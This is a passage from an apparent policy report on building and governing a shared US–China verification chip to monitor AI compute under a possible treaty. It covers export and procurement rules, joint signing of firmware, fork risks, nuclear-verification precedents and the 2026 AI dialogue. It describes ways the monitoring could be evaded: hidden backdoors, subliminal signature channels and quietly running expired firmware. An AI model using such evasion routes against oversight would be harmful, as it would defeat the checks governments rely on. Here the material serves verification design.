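A security chip made on a mature process therefore falls outside this part of the rule. TSMC appears to read it the same way. Two people familiar with its guidance told Reuters that affected Chinese customers could generally still order chips at 28 and 40 nm, as long as the chips did not use high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. A chip like Earl Grey needs neither. TSMC also plans to check customers' owners, packaging companies and shipping routes more closely, so even a permitted order could take longer.

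Morales (2026) reports in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that the rule covers many ordinary products at 16 and 14 nm, including chips for phones, televisions and cars. It could also cover other parts of a verification system. Earl Grey's faster companion chip, for example, might require a newer process, and the presumption would apply if a Chinese company designed the chip and TSMC made it. Caliptra has the same problem because it sits inside the AI processor. A Chinese fab would not face either problem in the same way, though SMIC's place on the Entity List would limit American help.

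BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could revise the rule. Broader policy is also unsettled. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes one camp in Washington that wants tighter controls to preserve the American lead and another that wants to keep China dependent on American computing. Rhodium thinks a muddled path between them is the most likely outcome. A verification chip would take years to develop, so its designers cannot assume that today's exemption for mature processes will last.

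### Rules on buying the other side's chips

Procurement bans might prevent the governments from installing the chips even if every export licence were granted. Section 5949 of the American defence authorisation act for 2023 bars federal agencies from buying electronic products or services that contain chips designed, produced or provided by the Chinese companies SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, or by their affiliates. CXMT and YMTC make memory chips. The ban takes effect on 23 December 2027 and does not require agencies to remove equipment they already have.

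The ban would apply to the two-chip arrangement, in which every monitored American server contains a Chinese-made chip. If SMIC made that chip, a federal agency could not buy the server, though a private data centre could, because Section 5949 limits only federal purchases. But large cloud companies also sell services to the government, so one with SMIC-made chips in its servers might have to keep separate machines for federal customers.

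The governments could use a Chinese fab that the law does not name, such as Hua Hong in Shanghai, but American officials could extend the ban to that fab if they found it to be connected to the Chinese government. Although agencies can also obtain waivers, a treaty that put Chinese chips in thousands of federal servers would need a standing exemption, since an agency could not reasonably apply for a waiver each time it bought a server.

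China also restricts foreign chips. In May 2023, its internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from Micron, an American memory company. A state testing centre publishes a list of processors it considers secure and reliable, which guides government purchases. The first list, published in December 2023, contained only Chinese products. In November 2025, Reuters reported that officials had told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. As of late 2026, according to Rhodium Group, Beijing is still trying to do without American chips to make China more self-reliant.

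These measures mostly concern main processors, memory and AI chips, so they may not cover a small security controller. Such a chip would have a harder time avoiding the suspicion behind them. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had them. An American-made verification chip would openly monitor Chinese computing, and some versions could block it.

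If a Chinese factory made the chip from OpenTitan's files, procurement would be easier. Since January 2026, Chinese government buyers have given domestic products a 20% price advantage when comparing bids, and whether a product counts as domestic depends mainly on where it is made. American or British RTL would not necessarily disqualify the chip, though a security review could still reject the design.

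China also controls exports of some security chips and related software and technology through its list of controlled commercial cryptography, so a Chinese company might need a licence to send a ShangMi chip to an American laboratory. In autumn 2026, China proposed further controls on AI, biopharmaceutical and solar technology, according to China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026). A root of trust does not obviously belong to any of these fields, but a broad definition of AI technology might cover firmware that measures training runs, so the treaty's negotiators would need to check the final text.

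### One circuit, from draft to test report

Suppose engineers at an American company and a Chinese company, neither on the Entity List, design a circuit that derives keys using SM3, the Chinese hash algorithm. They need the circuit to leak as little information as possible through its power use, and they want test chips from a fab in each country. The table gives a rough reading of how the rules apply to each step.

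| Act | Under present rules | What a treaty exemption would have to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Write the specification and RTL in a public repository | Looks free | Nothing |
| Explain an unpublished masking technique on a private call | May need an American licence | Technical discussions between named staff |
| Let the Chinese team use design software on a server in California | Looks free if the team receives no code, licence key or controlled technology | Continued access to the software |
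| Send American-made samples to the Chinese company | May need an American licence or a prior BIS review | Agreed numbers of samples for named laboratories |
| Send SMIC an unpublished layout and test program | Needs an American licence; BIS presumes denial unless production uses 200 mm wafers | Files for one design and one production line |
| Send Chinese-made samples to the American company | May need a Chinese licence | A matching Chinese exemption |
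| Publish the results of the power tests | Looks free, apart from results that reveal an unfixed flaw | Nothing |
| Exchange private reports on an unfixed flaw | May need an American licence in one direction; Chinese law may forbid it in the other | Confidential reports in both directions |
| Install SMIC-made chips in servers for an American agency | Section 5949 forbids the purchase from 23 December 2027 | A standing waiver or a change in the law |

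The problem with the private call is easy to fix. The American engineers could publish the masking technique first and then discuss only what they had published. In practice people say more than they planned to, and an answer to a follow-up question might contain something unpublished. The companies could instead hold their technical discussions in writing on a public forum, which would also leave a record for auditors.

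The shared server depends on BIS's long-held view that foreign users of software on an American server do not receive an export if they cannot download it and get no code, licence key or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley explains this view in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The November rule narrows BIS's position on remote computing without entirely reversing it. Simulating public RTL on such a server should be safe. Layout is riskier, because the Chinese engineers would see the fab's unpublished cells on their screens, and that might count as a release of technology.

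Reports on unfixed flaws are the hardest case, because publishing them would give attackers the details before anyone could repair the chips. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have prohibited people from giving unpublished details of a security flaw to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's provider. The Chinese engineers could therefore tell the American company if it counted as a provider of the shared chip, but they could not tell an American government agency. A Chinese provider must also report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, so the Chinese government could have the details before the joint team had finished checking them.

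The engineers can therefore get as far as tested RTL by working in public. After that, they need permission for what they cannot or should not publish: the fab's files, the physical samples, the workings of the tamper sensors and the details of unfixed flaws. These are mostly the parts that outsiders cannot audit, so a treaty that only endorsed the open design would leave the main gaps in auditing.

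The American export regulator, BIS, already has a licence exception that covers equipment the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear safeguards and items for inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. BIS could write a similar exception for the verification chip and limit it to one design, named laboratories and mature manufacturing processes. These limits would address much of the restrictionists' concern, because the exception would not help anyone make a fast processor. China's commerce ministry and its cryptography regulator would have to grant matching permission.

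BIS can withdraw an exception as quickly as it imposed and lifted the licence requirement for design software in 2025. If it did so after the chips were installed, the American side might be unable to send replacements or discuss a newly discovered flaw. The governments could reduce this risk by requiring a long notice period before either side ended its exemption and by storing spare chips in both countries.

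## Who would control a shared design, and what earlier cases show

Even if both governments granted the licences and agreed on a version of OpenTitan, the design would still need maintenance. Reviewers would find bugs, someone might steal a key, and new AI chips would need new monitoring firmware. Anyone can read a published design, but only a few people can change the official copy, and only the holders of the signing keys can change what installed chips run.

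### Decisions that continue after publication

Five kinds of decision would recur for as long as the chips were in use. Either government could use these decisions to block the other or to gain hidden access.

| Decision | As a veto | As a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a change to the source | One side keeps finding reasons to reject a fix | A contributor hides a weakness in a large, dull change |
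| Freezing a version for manufacture | One side always asks for another review | One side presses to freeze a version in which it has found a flaw |
| Signing firmware | One side withholds its signature | Whoever holds enough keys signs a version that nobody else has read |
| Handling reported flaws | The recipient sits on a report | The recipient exploits the flaw before others hear of it |
| Revoking keys | One side refuses to cancel a stolen key | The body that issues replacements certifies a key that belongs to no real chip |

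Attackers have already used accepted changes in this way. Someone calling themselves Jia Tan spent more than two years doing useful work on xz Utils, a compression tool found in most Linux systems, and earned the right to publish its releases. In early 2024, Jia Tan published two versions containing a backdoor. Part of the malicious code was in the release archives but not in the public repository, where reviewers would have looked. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor because remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. The two governments could avoid this trick by building everything from the repository themselves, but they would still have to decide how far to trust a contributor with a good record.

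Freezing a version matters more for chips than for ordinary software, because no update can repair the ROM. A government that knew of a flaw could therefore gain by voting to freeze the design early, and it would appear only to want to finish on time.

Revocation raises a different problem. If the United States could cancel the keys of Chinese chips on its own, it could make China appear to be breaking the agreement. If both governments had to consent, China could keep a stolen key valid by refusing. The verifier can always privately disbelieve a report, so the dispute would mostly be about whether China had still met its obligations.

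### An urgent patch that one side refuses

OpenTitan already separates the creator's keys from the owner's, and an agreement could require an American and a Chinese signature at both levels. Here is how that might work on a bad day, with version 7 of the reporting firmware installed in both countries:

1. American auditors discover that an operator who resets the chip at the right moment can make version 7 report too little computation.
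2. They send the Chinese side version 8, which fixes the flaw, and ask for a signature within three days.
3. The Chinese auditors reply that version 8 also changes the code that reads network traffic, and that they need six weeks to check it.
4. No chip will accept version 8 with only one signature, so every chip continues to run version 7.
5. The American agency still receives correctly signed reports from Chinese servers but can no longer rely on them. China now has the same problem with reports from American servers.

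Nobody outside the Chinese government could tell whether it was exploiting the flaw or doing the careful audit that the agreement requires. The Americans might also have hidden something in version 8 and counted on the emergency to get it through. Sending the fix with no other changes would make a refusal harder to defend, though even a small fix can contain a trick.

The governments could choose different signing rules, but each rule creates a danger of its own.

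| Who must sign | If one side refuses an urgent patch | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments | The flaw stays | Either can block any repair |
| Either government | The patch goes ahead | Either can run firmware that the other has not read, and only attestation would reveal it |
| Any two of three, including a third country | The other two can approve it | Two signers can act together against the third |
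| Both, but either can order a switch to a simpler version approved in advance | Chips switch to the simpler version | Either can reduce the monitoring whenever it likes |

Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto. Without one, the other signers could approve rules that slow a type of chip used mainly by one country. But as more signers get a veto, the rules depend more on the signer least worried about the risks of AI, because it can block every new restriction.

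Aarne and Petrie also consider firmware that expires, so that an operator cannot ignore an update. In their basic arrangement, all the signers approve each version, each version lasts perhaps three months, and a majority can extend the current one if talks on the next one stall. With only two signers, a majority means both, so either government could shut down all the machines by refusing to extend. If one signature were enough to extend a version, a government could agree to stricter firmware, secretly extend the old version and keep using it in some of its data centres. Attestation would expose the old firmware on any chip that reported, but an operator could claim that the missing chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each government's signing key inside a similar chip that numbers everything it signs, so that it could not approve two conflicting versions, but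 they leave the details to further research.

How tempting it would be to exploit a flaw depends on what the chip can do. Aarne and Petrie model an AI race between two powers and conclude that neither gains by breaking an agreement first as long as

    U × (1 − c) × w < 1

Here the value of keeping the agreement is 1, *U* is the value of winning the race, *c* is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both, and *w* is the chance that the first side to break the agreement wins. If *U* is 1.5 and *c* is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as *w* is below 74%. Raising *U* to 2 lowers that limit to 56%. These inputs are guesses, and the model treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe, but it shows why the size of the head start matters.

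A shared veto is much safer on chips that only report than on chips that also enforce rules. With report-only chips, a government that catches its rival cheating can respond at once with all its own machines, which keeps *w* fairly close to 50%. If the chips also enforce rules, a government that has found a way around them can use its machines freely while its rival's remain restricted, and refusing to sign a patch or an extension would prolong its lead.

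### Who decides now

RISC-V International, a Swiss non-profit association, maintains the instruction set. Its thousands of members range from individuals, who join free, to top-tier companies, which pay up to $250,000 a year. Top-tier members that pay the full fee each appoint a director and have a seat on the technical steering committee, while the lower tiers together elect a few directors. A working group drafts each new extension and publishes it for comment before the steering committee and the board vote on it. Once ratified, an extension's meaning does not change, so anyone who wants different behaviour has to propose another extension.

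Chinese organisations hold 12 of the 24 places in the top tier, by CSIS's count. Not every top-tier member has a board seat, other tiers also have directors, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Huawei compete with one another. If the top tier did vote alone and along national lines, the Chinese members could block a proposal but not pass one. Some Chinese members are state research institutes, but neither government has its own seat.

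A verification chip would depend little on these votes. Ibex uses instructions that RISC-V International ratified years ago, and the two governments could specify those versions in their agreement and ignore later ones.

Control of OpenTitan matters more, and China has much less of it. Member organisations guide the project through a governing board, a technical committee and working groups, according to OpenTitan, while lowRISC employs the engineers who maintain it. Commercial members get seats on the board and the technical committee and learn about plans early. Researchers and non-profits can join a free tier, take part in working groups and contribute code. The project's publicised partners have included Google, Nuvoton, Western Digital and ETH Zurich, but no company from mainland China. A Chinese company could try to join as a commercial member, but one seat among many would not give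 Beijing a veto.

At OpenTitan, developers called committers review and merge ordinary changes. Two committers must authorise in writing any change to certain finished hardware files. A treaty body could copy this rule and require one committer from each country.

The current process for handling security flaws would need more work. Researchers report flaws privately to lowRISC's security team, which investigates and fixes them before publishing anything. lowRISC is British, so a British organisation learns of each reported flaw first, and Britain shares signals intelligence with the United States more closely than with almost any other country. Chinese officials could not check whether lowRISC handled every report properly. Under an agreement, researchers could send each report to both governments at the same time, encrypted separately for each.

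A project's leaders must also obey the law where they live. In October 2024, the maintainers of Linux removed about a dozen Russian developers from the list of people responsible for parts of the system, citing compliance with sanctions. The Russians could still copy and change Linux, but they no longer helped decide what went into the official version. British or American sanctions could likewise exclude Chinese contributors from decisions about the official version of OpenTitan.

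### The freedom to fork

OpenTitan's licence allows anyone to fork the project, which means copying it and developing the copy independently. The RISC-V specifications are also free to copy and adapt, so neither government could lock the other out of the design. If lowRISC rejected every Chinese proposal, Chinese engineers could immediately copy the repository and develop it themselves. The threat of a fork also gives the current maintainers a reason to compromise.

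But a fork copies only the files. Installed chips would still trust the signing keys the factory loaded into them, so the owners of a fork could not update those chips without the old signers' help. Their new chips would produce different hashes from the agreed ones, and the other government would have to audit the changes before accepting a report from them. Laboratory results and formal proofs would apply only to the parts the two versions still shared.

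The two versions would also diverge. After Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, was discovered in April 2014, developers from the OpenBSD operating system forked the library to create LibreSSL, and Google forked it to create BoringSSL. The three libraries now have different features and bugs, and a fix for one often needs rewriting before it works in another. For web browsers this is a manageable nuisance, and some variety even helps. If an American and a Chinese root of trust diverged in the same way, the governments would have something close to the two-chip arrangement with independent designs, and twice as much to audit.

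The right to fork therefore protects each government's ability to make its own chips, but it doesn't help persuade the other government to keep trusting what those chips report.

### The case for designing a new chip together

A government that doubts lowRISC could ask for a new design that both countries develop together from the start. Neither side would have had years of private access to it before the other joined, and Chinese engineers would know the reasons for each choice from having debated it. The design could include both American and Chinese cryptography from the start. It could also be made for chips whose owners are hostile, whereas OpenTitan was designed for owners who want honest reports.

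Aarne and Petrie favour joint design mainly for the tamper-proof enclosure, where formal proofs help least. They expect an international body to start with an interim standard based on existing technology and later replace it with a permanent one. The permanent standard could combine existing logic and firmware with a newly designed enclosure.

Explaining every choice to a rival is hard because an honest engineer may have a secret reason for one. Aarne and Petrie mention DES, an American encryption standard from the 1970s that people suspected the NSA of weakening. IBM designed DES with the NSA's advice, and neither would fully explain the tables at the centre of the cipher. Around 1990, academic cryptographers rediscovered a method of attack that the tables resisted unusually well, and IBM later confirmed that its designers had known of the method and kept it secret. The unexplained tables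 had made the cipher stronger. But DES's 56-bit key was too short, as critics had said from the beginning. A rule that rejected every unexplained choice would have excluded the good tables along with the short key.

A new chip would also lack OpenTitan's record. Ibex has a formal proof, Earl Grey has been manufactured and tested by a laboratory that tried to break it, and lowRISC's engineers have been fixing OpenTitan's bugs for years. A joint team would start over and make new mistakes, and each government might place people on it who were secretly assigned to plant a flaw or bring back useful techniques.

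The strongest version of the joint approach would probably start with OpenTitan's public logic and focus new work on the parts where OpenTitan offers least: the noise source, the enclosure, key loading and the rules for updates. Both governments would then have a stake in the closed parts while still using the open ones. A state determined to reject anything of Western origin would not accept this, but it might not accept a joint team either.

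### Equipment that rivals have shared

Rival states have shared security equipment several times, though never in quite this way. The most useful cases come from nuclear arms control, where inspectors also want evidence from objects whose owners have secrets to protect.

Britain and Norway began work in 2007 on an information barrier, a device that measures a secret object and reveals only the answer to an agreed question. An inspector wants to know whether a sealed container holds weapons plutonium, but the full measurement would reveal details of the weapon. Their device recorded gamma rays, checked whether they indicated weapons plutonium, and switched on a green or red light. Engineers from both countries designed it together and kept it simple. To build trust in the hardware, they planned to make several identical units and let inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take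 apart.

This is close to what a shared verification chip would need, except that Britain and Norway are allies. They acted out distrust in exercises. In one, Norway played the nuclear power and Britain played the inspector.

The Trilateral Initiative did involve rivals. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked out how the agency could inspect plutonium from dismantled weapons. Their equipment also reduced a secret measurement to a few lights, which showed whether the plutonium was present, was weapons-grade and exceeded an agreed mass. The experts had separate words for two fears that a verification chip also raises. The host had to *certify* that the equipment would not leak secrets, and the inspectors had to *authenticate* it, or satisfy themselves that its results were correct. Any equipment that only one side had handled failed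 the other side's test.

American laboratories demonstrated prototypes, and a Russian nuclear laboratory later built its own working system, which it showed to American visitors in 2009, seven years after the initiative ended. The parties had largely settled the text of a model agreement but never brought it into force, so nobody had to govern changes to equipment in use.

The nuclear test-ban treaty is an earlier case of rival states jointly setting requirements for verification equipment. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, provides for 337 stations and laboratories around the world to detect nuclear explosions, and about nine-tenths of them are running. The United States, Russia and China all host some. Equipment at each station signs its data with a private key kept there, and any member state can check the signature. Tamper sensors guard the instruments. A commission of the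 member states in Vienna sets and revises the technical requirements, normally by consensus, and the stations buy much of their equipment from commercial suppliers that meet those requirements.

This system has kept working through bad political relations. The treaty is still not in force, neither the United States nor China has ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. But monitoring with a seismometer is easier than monitoring with a verification chip, because a seismometer measures ground vibrations, which the host country does not keep secret.

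Even so, the data worried both superpowers when they first considered such stations. Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, designed stations to go inside the Soviet Union. American officials feared that the Soviets would forge the readings, and expected the Soviets to fear hidden messages in anything encrypted. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, saw that public-key signatures could satisfy both sides, because the host could read all the data and check each signature but not forge one. In 1978, Simmons also realised that the signature could carry a hidden message. In a related plan to monitor 1,000 missile silos, ten hidden bits would have been enough to identify any one silo. A rigged verification chip could use the same kind of channel today.

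When the Moscow–Washington hotline opened in August 1963, the two rivals used the same cipher machine, the ETCRRM, which a Norwegian manufacturer sold commercially. It combined each character of a message with a random character from a paper tape, which the operators used once and destroyed. Knowing how the machine worked was not enough to read a message, as long as the tape was random and stayed secret. Each country made the tapes for the messages it sent and delivered them through its embassy in the other's capital. This arrangement let both countries encrypt the link without revealing any of their own ciphers.

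The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated changes to the hotline equipment. A 1984 agreement added fax machines and small computers that mixed the signal with random data from floppy disks. The United States was to supply the disks for both countries until the Soviet Union could make its own. However, both governments used the equipment to keep their messages secret from everyone else, not to catch each other cheating.

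A shared approval process can also become a political weapon, as it did under the Open Skies Treaty. The treaty let its members fly over one another's territory with cameras and required them to certify each new aircraft and sensor jointly. In September 2018, the United States refused to certify a new Russian aircraft with digital cameras, although experts from other members had examined and accepted it. The United States reversed that decision later that month. It left the treaty in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021.

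| Case | Were the parties rivals? | Did they design it together? | Could each build it? | Did they govern changes jointly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK–Norway information barrier | No | Yes | Yes | Only during development |
| Trilateral Initiative | Yes | Partly | Yes, apart from the IAEA | No; it never entered service |
| Test-ban stations | Yes | Only the requirements | Mostly | Yes |
| Hotline cipher equipment | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
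| Open Skies cameras | Yes | Only the limits | Yes, or buy it | Yes, with disputes |

No row has an unqualified yes in all four columns, and only Britain and Norway, which are allies, fully designed their equipment together. Secrecy seems to explain much of this. Rivals managed to govern equipment together when it was simple or its output was not secret. When the equipment had to handle one side's secrets, the parties either were allies or never used it.

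Some researchers have responded by making the electronics even simpler. In 2019, the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built an information barrier around the 6502, the processor in the Apple II home computer. A chip made in the 1970s could hardly contain a trojan aimed at a warhead inspection decades later, and it has only a few thousand transistors, which an inspector can see under a microscope. Earl Grey is far more complex, and an old home-computer processor could not do Earl Grey's work at a useful speed.

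### Crypto AG and the trouble with neutral suppliers

If neither government trusts the other to run the project, they might turn to a company or foundation in a neutral country. The strongest reason for caution is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments, many of which chose it because it was Swiss. In 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company. For years afterwards, they had its engineers weaken the machines sold to many customers so that American and German codebreakers could read the messages. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. Journalists revealed the arrangement in February 2020.

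Most of the company's employees did not know who owned it. Hans Bühler, a salesman, spent about nine months in an Iranian prison in 1992 on suspicion of spying, apparently without knowing that the machines were rigged. An inspector who interviewed honest staff and checked the Swiss company register would not have discovered the owners or the rigging.

The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG because they already suspected its links with the West. China would probably have the same suspicion of any neutral organisation that offered to manage a shared chip, and it could cite Crypto AG as a precedent.

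OpenTitan's users can compare their chips with a public design, which Crypto AG's customers could not do with their machines. If a supplier weakened the SM3 or ECDSA code, either government could feed it test data and see that the results were wrong. RISC-V International's Swiss address is therefore fairly harmless, since its only product is a public document. A neutral factory or key-loading centre would be riskier, because it could copy a private key without altering the design, and its reputation for neutrality would make customers less likely to check.

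### What has no precedent

Rival governments have shared cipher equipment, agreed on the electronics for an inspection, relied on signed data from each other's territory, and jointly approved hardware changes. Nobody has combined these arrangements in one programmable device. A shared OpenTitan chip would handle the prover's secrets, both rivals would manufacture it from one design, and both would have to keep approving its software while it was in use.

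Two practical differences make the combination harder. The test-ban system has a few hundred sites, which inspectors can visit, while an AI agreement might need a chip beside each of a million processors. The hotline could also run for years on the same equipment, but a serious firmware flaw needs a fix within days, which is difficult for a commission that works by consensus.

The United States and China also have less experience of this kind of work with each other than either had with Moscow. China was never a party to the American–Soviet missile treaties or to Open Skies. American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories ran a technical exchange in the 1990s, and in 1998 they demonstrated equipment for protecting and accounting for nuclear material at an institute in Beijing. The exchange ended soon afterwards, amid American accusations that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets. Engineers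 working jointly on a root of trust could face similar accusations, even without evidence.

### The dialogue of 2026

The two governments have at least begun to talk about AI. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state groups. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue.

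That July, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the dialogue should stay modest. They want technical experts to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks such as cyberattacks, without aiming for binding limits or even shared norms. In their view, neither side should make its own precautions depend on concessions from the other. They point to a May 2024 meeting in Geneva, where the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Washington had sent technical experts, while Beijing had sent mostly political and foreign-policy officials.

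MacCarthy and Schonander report that Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, thinks the talks should go further and aim for agreements that put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo does not expect arms control, but thinks a crisis mechanism is possible, with red lines on matters such as cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both ideas too ambitious for the next phase, before the two sides have built some trust.

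A shared verification chip fits badly with a modest dialogue, because it makes sense only if the governments have promised each other something that needs checking. MacCarthy and Schonander also want to keep export controls out of the talks, but without export licences the joint engineering could hardly go beyond public source code. Experts in a modest dialogue could still do some useful groundwork without either government promising to install anything. They could compare methods of testing a root of trust, or see whether both sides' auditors reach the same verdict on a published block of OpenTitan.

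China and the United States held a first session of the AI dialogue during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led it in New York, CCTV News reported in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Both are mainly economic officials, and the session was part of the existing trade consultations, so it was quite different from the meeting of specialists that MacCarthy and Schonander had in mind.

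During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments formally established the dialogue, planned another round for November and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government called it an "AI Dialogue", in texts quoted by ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). This difference is trivial, but the two governments would have to agree on every word of a shared chip specification.

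Bessent described the agenda on 10 November, shortly before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. The two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to the same article, Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements left out who would staff the incident channel and what would happen after an alert.

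Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military operations that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It is less clear whether the November round of the dialogue took place as a separate session. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the military understanding will work. The understanding resembles Joe Biden and Xi's 2024 statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander offer that statement as a model because neither side made its restraint conditional on the other's.

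None of these public accounts mentions verification, by chips or any other means. Officials may have raised it in private, but Washington and Beijing have so far publicly committed only to talk, to warn each other and to keep humans involved, and neither has said it wants a way to check any of these commitments. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where, according to AsiaOne, the unfinished business includes tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce.
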